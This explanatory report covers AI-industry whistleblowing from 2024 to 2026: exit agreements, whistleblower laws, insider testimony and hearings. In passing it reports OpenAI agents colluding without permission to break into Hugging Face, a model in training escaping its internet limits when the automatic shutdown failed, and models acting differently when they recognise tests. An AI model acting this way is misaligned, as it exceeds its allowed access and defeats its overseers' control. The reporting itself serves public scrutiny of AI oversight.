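He said that OpenAI dismissed him for leaking a brainstorming document on safety, and that he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Both accounts can be partly true, because a company may sincerely object to the sharing of a document and also be glad to lose an employee who has annoyed his managers.

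None of the four published an internal test report or review like the Hanauer memorandum. The most important company documents that became public in 2024 were employment contracts.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, in the form of units that gave them a share of its profits. Employees earn these units, or "vest" in them, after a period of service, and people normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave.

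On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to the passage Willison (2024) quoted that day, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. A former employee who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

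The secrecy clause mattered as much as the financial threat. When a former employee stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether that person had no complaint or had signed an agreement not to voice it, because anyone who signed was not allowed to explain.

Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Few employees could have afforded to risk that much, so the people free to speak in early 2024 were a small and unusual group whose views are not a fair sample of what OpenAI's staff thought.

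Altman replied the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the company's exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* also reports his statement that the company had never used the provision.

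That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. Piper found two cases in which people had seven days to sign, which left them little time to find out whether the company was bluffing. She then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad powers over employees' equity. They make it harder to believe that he knew nothing, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

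On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released most of them from the ban on criticising the company. The ban remained in agreements where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. People bound by such an agreement might still have been unable to disclose it.

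The exit agreements have the clearest link to a changed decision of anything OpenAI's former staff disclosed in 2024. The evidence was a document, the company conceded that it was genuine, and the remedy placed little burden on the company. Ordinary confidentiality duties remained. A former employee could now say publicly that the company had rushed a test, but could still be sued for publishing the test schedule.

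### The letter, the complaint and the hearing

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) also lists Anthropic among the employers, because Nanda had once worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

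*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed risks from misinformation to human extinction and noted that the companies had acknowledged them. The letter described no particular incident, so it added no evidence about any model. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

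They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let current and former staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, so long as they protected trade secrets.
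4. It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. The fourth went much further because it let an employee decide when the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that someone would decide too early. The signatories answered that a company could avoid this by providing a channel that worked.

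In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Someone with no knowledge of AI could check much of this by reading the contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman that year about the allegedly illegal agreements, according to Grassley's office.

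Saunders testified on 17 September 2024 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified. Besides the security weaknesses, Saunders discussed o1, a model OpenAI had released a few days earlier. He said it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding OpenAI had itself published. He also thought AI as capable as people at most work might be only three years away.

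These three kinds of statement deserve different treatment because the security weaknesses were inside knowledge, the finding about o1 was public, and the forecast was an informed opinion. Senators could question Saunders about all of them, but OpenAI had no opportunity to cross-examine him, whereas the reactor manufacturers had cross-examined Ford and Kendall in 1972.

### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

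Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. His case was the closest anyone had come to subjecting a frontier AI developer to the kind of discovery seen in nuclear licensing disputes. Both sides had to hand over internal messages, and people who had run OpenAI answered hostile questions under oath.

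On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and Wainwright, asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that could have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The twelve said that senior managers had repeatedly told staff how important this control was, and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. In a declaration, one of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

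The former employees were good witnesses to what managers had told them, but had no special authority on whether a court should enforce it. On 5 May, less than four weeks after they filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The company said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the restructuring. The brief may have helped, but the attorneys general more likely caused the change because they could block the plan.

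Discovery produced more direct evidence about the company's leaders. Sutskever had voted with the board majority that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors before the vote. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

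Anyone who read the memorandum through a leak would have seen a damning document by a founder of the company. The deposition showed that parts of it were second-hand. Those parts could still be true, but readers now knew to ask Murati and the others before relying on them. Nobody tested Leike's post or Kokotajlo's interviews in this way.

Parts of Brockman's private journal also became public in January 2026. In entries from 2017, he weighed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk and worried that Musk could fairly say the founders had not been honest with him. Earlier filings included the founders' emails about money, control and the danger of one person controlling a very powerful AI.

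Very little of this would help someone decide whether a particular model was safe. The journal and most of the emails concern who would own and run the company. Sutskever's memorandum is indirectly relevant to safety, because directors who oversee a safety process have to rely on what the chief executive tells them about it. Discovery was based on Musk's claims about a broken promise to a charity, so the court had no reason to ask for the records that would have tested Leike's claim about computing time or Saunders's about access controls.

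After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors applied a three-year limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. Musk said he would appeal. The Miami Herald reported that the judge thought he might struggle, because the date his time ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

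The verdict therefore does not establish whether what the insiders said was true. PBS reported that OpenAI's founders maintained Musk had known of their plans all along, which fits the verdict that he sued too late. The Black Fox intervenors also nearly failed because they were late when they first asked for the Reed Report. Musk's case more closely resembles that of the Zimmer owners, whose commercial lawsuit against General Electric made parts of that report public after years of public requests had failed. Musk, a rich founder with a rival AI company, could sue because he had given OpenAI money, so a member of the public who was only worried could not have brought his case.

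### Who the law protects

By December 2026, staff at AI companies had some legal protection that the people who left OpenAI in 2024 lacked. The table compares California's SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposed in Congress, and the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which now also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive and AI Act |
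|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Pending in the Senate | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, directors, shareholders and job applicants |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could allow theft | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act |
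| Who may receive it | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, managers, or colleagues with power to act | The employer or the responsible authorities |
| Disclosure to the public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |
| Disclosure to an outside researcher | Not protected | Not protected | No separate protection |

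#### California

SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 letter, because it lets an employee report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, which the text passed by the California Legislature defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

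An employee probably cannot calculate this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. However, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

The law also leaves unclear who counts as "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it causes loss or injury, so a broad reading might cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only a few members of the safety team. The definition does not mention former employees, and it excludes contractors entirely. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to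 the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who could benefit. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see it.

Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency. SB 53 gave them more to report by creating new legal duties. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework says that a board will review each model before it is tested on the public, an employee who learns that the company skipped the review can report a breach of SB 53, which was not yet law when Kokotajlo described the tests in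 India.

The law also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports to the listed recipients. It does not address promises not to criticise the company in public, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could still stop someone from speaking to a journalist.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, as it has in nuclear workers' cases since 1992. A court can order temporary relief early in a case, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Richard Parks, by contrast, won his job back in 1983 but lost the benefit while Bechtel appealed.

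According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, although an employee can also sue for damages. The institute doubts that the Attorney General has a clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. The public may learn little either way, because the Attorney General publishes only anonymous, aggregated information about the reports. These rules were in force when OpenAI dismissed staff in October 2026.

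#### Congress

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. It would protect more people than SB 53 and set a lower threshold for reporting. An employee or contractor could report a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without showing that 50 people might die. They could also report a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, which is almost exactly what Saunders described. The bill covers disclosures to members of Congress, so it would have covered his testimony. It is doubtful that SB 53 would have, because it does not define "federal authority".

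Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. A successful complainant would be entitled to reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

The bill would have done less for Kokotajlo. It forbids employers to punish people for making a report, including after they leave, which probably covers cancelling their equity. But OpenAI threatened his equity over whether he would sign an exit agreement, before he had reported anything. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to ban confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage protected reports, following the SEC's rule. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile,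 or when the danger is serious and imminent. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues also urged Congress to expand the bill.

By early November 2026, the bill had many supporters but had made little progress. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the head of the Senate committee handling it. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

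Another federal bill could weaken California's protections without mentioning whistleblowers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. If it overrode those parts of SB 53, it would remove most of the new breaches that employees outside the safety team can report. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

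#### The European Union

The directive covers the widest range of people. It also protects colleagues and relatives from reprisals, which matters because both members of a couple often work for AI companies. It protects only reports of breaches of the law, but that is less of a limit than it was for OpenAI's staff in 2024, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models adequately against theft. Ignoring a serious danger can therefore be a breach. In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports.

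Of the three, only the European rules protect some disclosures to the public. A person may go public if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, normally three months. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to get the breach dealt with effectively. This comes close to the fourth principle in the 2024 letter. But the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract may not be able to rely on it against an American employer.

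An employee who wants an outside expert's opinion before going to the authorities is still unprotected. Aschenbrenner said he sent his document to three researchers for comment. They were neither his managers nor a regulator, and a private email is not a public disclosure under the directive. The nuclear engineers who doubted their own calculations had the same difficulty, but opponents of a plant could at least invite them to explain those doubts at a hearing.

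## AI researchers' resignations and sworn testimony in 2026

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned three former AI researchers and representatives of four AI companies about AI's dangers. No AI hearing has been more like the Joint Committee's 1976 hearings, where four engineers who had just resigned explained what they thought was wrong with American reactors. But most of the AI researchers who left in 2026 talked more about their fears than about what they had seen at work.

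The year's public departures began in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that Sharma did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at about the same time. OpenAI also dismissed an executive who, according to Tech Brew (2026), had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't establish why she was dismissed.

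That same week, Anthropic published a safety report on its latest model. Tech Brew quoted the report as finding an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including in chemical weapons development. This finding, from the company itself, was more useful to an outsider than Sharma's letter.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He therefore knew firsthand how the companies made their models more capable, but mostly other people checked whether the models were dangerous.

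He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human help.

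Coxon said the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. His claim is a moderate one about working conditions, and his former colleagues could contradict it if it was wrong.

Two senior colleagues backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that employees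 tended to be more worried the more senior they were. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Hubinger and Marks spoke for themselves, whereas the list of 28 doubting colleagues that P. L. Rittenhouse read out at the emergency cooling hearing was hearsay. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan may be the most useful statement in the episode, because he runs the research that would have to produce the plan and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer. Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody else has such a plan either, and that superintelligence does not exist yet.

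Chief executive Dario Amodei gave the company's most substantial public response to the alarm four days after Coxon's posts. In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the idea of slowing down, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". In the essay, Amodei concedes much of what Coxon had said about the race, though he may have been working on it before Coxon left.

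### How the companies came to testify

Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, called the hearing in September and wanted the companies to testify under oath. She could subpoena them, but the Council rarely used that power. City & State NY's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that she had issued no subpoenas in her eight months as speaker.

Meta agreed to attend the hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after Menin threatened to subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit, which makes the Grok models, did not respond to requests, so on 28 September she issued a subpoena requiring Musk or another representative to testify. Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, reported that this was her first subpoena. SpaceX replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City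 Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

The Council had also called Altman and other company heads, as Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reported. The companies sent less senior people, all of whom appeared by video:

| Company | Representative | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities |
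| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations |
| Google | Alice Friend | Director of AI and emerging technology policy |
| Meta | Shane Cahill | AI policy director for legislation |

Only Graham ran a team that tested models. In the 1976 inquiries, General Electric sent the manager of its emergency cooling analysis to answer questions about spray nozzles. A policy director can describe what a company intends to do, but probably knows less about why a particular safeguard failed.

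Coxon testified in person. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, appeared remotely. All four company representatives testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. The report does not specify whether the Council also swore in the former employees.

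### What the witnesses said

Coxon told the Council that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. One of the Council's bills would require a "kill switch". Asked about this, Coxon said it might help in the short term but that the companies needed to slow down. Asked how to balance safety against competition with China, Turner said a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would be everyone's adversary and might one day be more powerful than China. Kokotajlo called for more openness and slower development.

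The company witnesses assured the Council that they took safety seriously. Menin asked them how likely the worst case was. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those was acceptable. According to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), Menin called this answer "flippant at best". The other three could not give a figure either. They also did not give Menin a direct answer about who would be legally liable if a model caused deaths or serious financial harm.

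Dwyer's answer was better than it sounded, though Menin's irritation is understandable. Any figure would have been a guess, and a precise one might have misled the Council more than an admission of ignorance. Dwyer also offered a standard the Council could have used. She said companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control.

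That is close to a promise to write a safety case. A lawyer in a reactor licensing proceeding would have asked to see the safety case for the model OpenAI was then training, and would have asked who had reviewed it and which steps they doubted. Press accounts of the nearly ten-hour hearing do not mention anyone asking for the safety case.

The AI critics had a more sympathetic chair than the nuclear engineers had in 1976. Senator Pastore, the chair in 1976, had long promoted nuclear power, while Menin was sponsoring a package of AI bills and had invited Coxon. But Congress could send the engineers' charges to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members understood reactors and could ask the agency for its records. The city has an office that oversees how its agencies use algorithms, but no body with comparable access to the companies' models.

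The charges were also harder to check. When the General Electric engineers complained about cracked pipes, the company had to say how many plants had cracks. Companies can answer a complaint that they "move fast and break things" with equally general assurances that they are committed to safety.

### SpaceX's turn

Before the hearing on 5 October began, Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX later agreed to testify before the Council's technology committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). Because the company gave way to the threat, no court decided whether the Council could force it to appear.

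Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's global head of government affairs, testified by video on 16 October. So did Devin Kim, one of the AI unit's first employees, whom the company had dismissed. The Spanish news agency EFE's report *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* says Kim told the committee that the company considered tasteful nudes acceptable. Castillo Madrid avoided commenting on Kim's dismissal.

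Menin said she had seen Grok generate sexualised images using her face within seconds, and that it had offered to make them more sexual. She called the company's testimony "not credible".

Kim's evidence was about a much smaller danger than human extinction, but it was easier to use because he described a company policy, and Menin could compare his account with how the product behaved. Her test contradicts an assurance that the safeguards were working, but it does not prove what the policy was, since a model can produce images that its developer has forbidden.

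### David Robinson and the nuclear comparison

Two days before the first hearing, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

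Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. He said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots. He thought it was too dangerous for agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, because trial and error guarantees some errors, and a sufficiently bad one might leave no chance to try again.

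He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him on the need for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". If an operator pushes the wrong button, another safeguard should catch the mistake before it causes a disaster.

Robinson's example came from OpenAI's disclosures. After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company tightened its security. Then a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an account of the essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, although it was supposed to. Robinson argued that a company handling such systems should have had more safeguards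 and tested them better.

Robinson knew from experience how OpenAI worked, and described the mistakes as typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" there. He had no comparable experience of reactors, and nuclear plants have a worse record than his comparison suggests. Redundancy was the rule at Indian Point too, yet Robert Pollard found safety cables for duplicate systems running through the same tunnel. Zimmer had thorough, carefully planned inspection procedures, but inspectors did not follow them. Nuclear plants came closer to the standard Robinson admires partly because outsiders and dissenting staff could point to a written requirement and show that a plant did not meet it.

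Redundancy also works best against independent failures. An AI agent trying to escape may try each safeguard until it finds a weakness, so adding another layer may help less than it would in a reactor. Robinson asked in the WBOI interview what would happen if a model became better at escaping than people were at containing it, and concluded that the model would have to want to do the right thing. His essay therefore called for new science as well as borrowed engineering, and warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards.

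It is less clear how to put the comparison into practice. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, an Argentine report, says Robinson admitted that he was still working this out. In the interview he said government could make redundancy an expectation. He did not explain whether that meant a licence, an on-site inspector or a public hearing, the parts of nuclear regulation that gave insiders somewhere to take their evidence.

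OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring of models. It said it paused training or held models back when necessary. This would reasonably answer a charge that OpenAI was doing nothing, but Robinson had not made that charge.

### New facts, known facts and judgement

The table sorts the main claims by how much they depended on inside knowledge.

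| Person | New information | Confirmation of what was known | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | How staff at both companies regarded the risks | Developers lack reliable control over their models | Loss of control is more likely than not |
| Hubinger and Marks | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence; its senior staff are more worried | Models had broken out of test environments | A chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade (Hubinger) |
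| Turner | None reported | None reported | Misaligned AI could be a worse adversary than China |
| Kokotajlo | None reported | The industry's "move fast" culture | Companies should slow down and disclose more |
| Robinson | How hurriedly OpenAI worked between launches | The Hugging Face attack and the failed automatic shutdown | Laboratories need the redundancy of nuclear plants |
| Dwyer | OpenAI's witness had no estimate of the risk of catastrophe | OpenAI tests its models and sometimes pauses training | Even a 1 per cent risk would be unacceptable |
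| Kim | SpaceX's AI unit allowed some nude images | Grok could produce sexualised images | None reported |

The first column contains little, and most of it concerns attitudes rather than tests or incidents. Newspapers could report only a fraction of a ten-hour hearing, so the witnesses may have given new information that went unreported.

Pollard had accused the NRC's staff of leaving known problems out of their public safety reports. Robinson oversaw OpenAI's public reports, so he was well placed to notice similar omissions there, but press accounts of his essay mention no test result that OpenAI removed or softened. That is mildly reassuring about the reports, although a confidentiality agreement might have kept him from disclosing such changes.

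### The case against the witnesses

None of the former researchers is reported to have brought the Council an internal document or named one for it to demand. This was a missed opportunity, because Menin had just shown she was willing to use a subpoena. A witness who named an incident review by title and date would have given her something much more useful to ask for than Musk's attendance.

The witnesses had some excuse for not producing confidential documents. Former employees can still face legal action for disclosing them, and the companies had already published accounts of their most alarming failures. But the witnesses could have named a document without handing it over, as Richard Hubbard did with the Reed Report in 1976.

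Critics also suspected the witnesses' motives. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity might make the companies seem more valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer about financial motives, but future witnesses would find it harder to give if the Council passed Menin's bill to pay whistleblowers part of the fines from their reports.

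Ideology is harder to rule out. Many AI safety researchers shared a set of ideas about catastrophic risk before they joined a company, much as the three General Electric engineers belonged to the same Californian foundation. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* found Robinson more persuasive because he was not a programmer and came from outside that circle, sceptical of both the industry's promises and its predictions of catastrophe. After three years he could no longer dismiss the arguments for catastrophic risk. The writer added that it is difficult to work anywhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions, so Robinson's change of mind might reflect his colleagues' views as well as what he learned.

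The forecasts deserve the least weight. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* points out that nobody can test a prediction of human extinction. It reports that Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and was chief scientist at Britain's AI safety institute, put the probability at about 50 per cent. Hubinger's figure was "greater than 10 percent" within a decade. The two men may have had different periods in mind, but estimates this far apart suggest that working inside an AI laboratory is not enough to establish how likely extinction is.

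Outsiders shared these worries. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. These forecasts show what the people building these systems believe. If a company's own alignment researchers put the danger above 10 per cent, a regulator has good reason to ask why the company considers its next model safe, even if their estimate is wrong.

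### What had followed by December

Among other things, the ten bills before the Council would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone uses them in the city, make developers provide a way for a person to shut a model down, and let people harmed by AI sue. Menin was promoting the package before the hearing, so the witnesses can claim only to have supported it. The city also has limited power over companies whose models operate across state lines.

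The Council passed one technology bill in November. It bans using personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, and has little to do with losing control of AI. On 3 December the Council passed six bills on electric bicycles, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026). It had apparently not voted on the ten AI bills by then.

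The White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. The task force had 120 days from early October, so its recommendations were not due until early 2027. President Trump had already rejected binding rules in favour of a voluntary agreement with the companies.

The clearest changes came from the companies, but most had other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work over the summer, before Coxon resigned, because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, days before Robinson's essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators is the likeliest exception, since it followed Coxon's posts within the week. But more than 1,300 employees of AI companies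 had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research.

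## The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI had just tried something similar. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together, without permission, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its internal records of the incident. Five weeks after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI dismissed the employee who was their main technical contact, along with two of his colleagues.

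### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two of the outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and worked under contract to METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to one of OpenAI's models.

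By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and had spoken at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

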